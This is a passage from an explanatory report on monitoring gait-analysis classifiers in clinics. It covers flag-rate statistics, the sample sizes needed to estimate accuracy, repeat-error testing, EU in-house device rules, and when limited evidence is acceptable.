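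Clinics can do some monitoring themselves. Confirming a diagnosis may take months, but a clinic can immediately see what share of people the classifier flags and how many recordings fail. Suppose a clinic tests 50 people a month and the classifier normally flags 30 percent of them. Chance alone would typically move the monthly figure by about 6.5 percentage points, so a rise to 40 percent in one month would mean little. If the figure averaged 40 percent over six months, the rise would be almost four times the typical chance variation and worth investigating.

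The rate at which the classifier flags people can also stay stable while errors increase, because extra false alarms and extra misses can cancel out. The clinic still needs to compare a sample of labels with later diagnoses, including those of people the classifier did not flag. After a software update, the clinic can run old recordings through both versions. Recording a few of the same people at intervals would help detect changes in the equipment, although their gait will also vary.

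### The cost of strict requirements

Strict testing is hardest for small clinics and rare disorders. If a classifier's true sensitivity is about 90 percent, researchers need about 140 patients with the disorder to estimate it to within 5 percentage points. A clinic that sees five new patients a year with the disorder would need 28 years. Ten such clinics working together would need less than three years, but they would have to agree on how to record walking and diagnose patients. They would also have to report results for each clinic, since pooled accuracy can hide a failure at one clinic.

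Measuring repeat error takes fewer people. Thirty patients who each return once while their condition is stable are enough to estimate the typical error in a score reasonably well, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.8 to 1.3 times the observed value. This test does not require a large healthy group or new diagnoses. Patients must make an extra trip, however, which may be difficult for those whose walking is most impaired.

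The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the July 2026 changes to European law simplify documentation for smaller companies. The EU's Medical Device Regulation also lets a hospital make and use its own device, under certain conditions, if no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. The hospital must still meet the relevant safety and performance requirements but avoids much of the process required for a commercial product. This could help a specialist centre treating a rare disorder for which no company considers a device worth the cost.

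The case for relaxing evidence requirements is strongest when the alternative is no gait assessment and errors are easy to correct. A small clinic might reasonably use a classifier backed by limited evidence to decide which recordings an expert reads first, if the expert eventually reads them all. It would need much better evidence before using the same classifier to choose an operation, even for a rare disorder, because a wrong operation is no less harmful when there are few patients to study.
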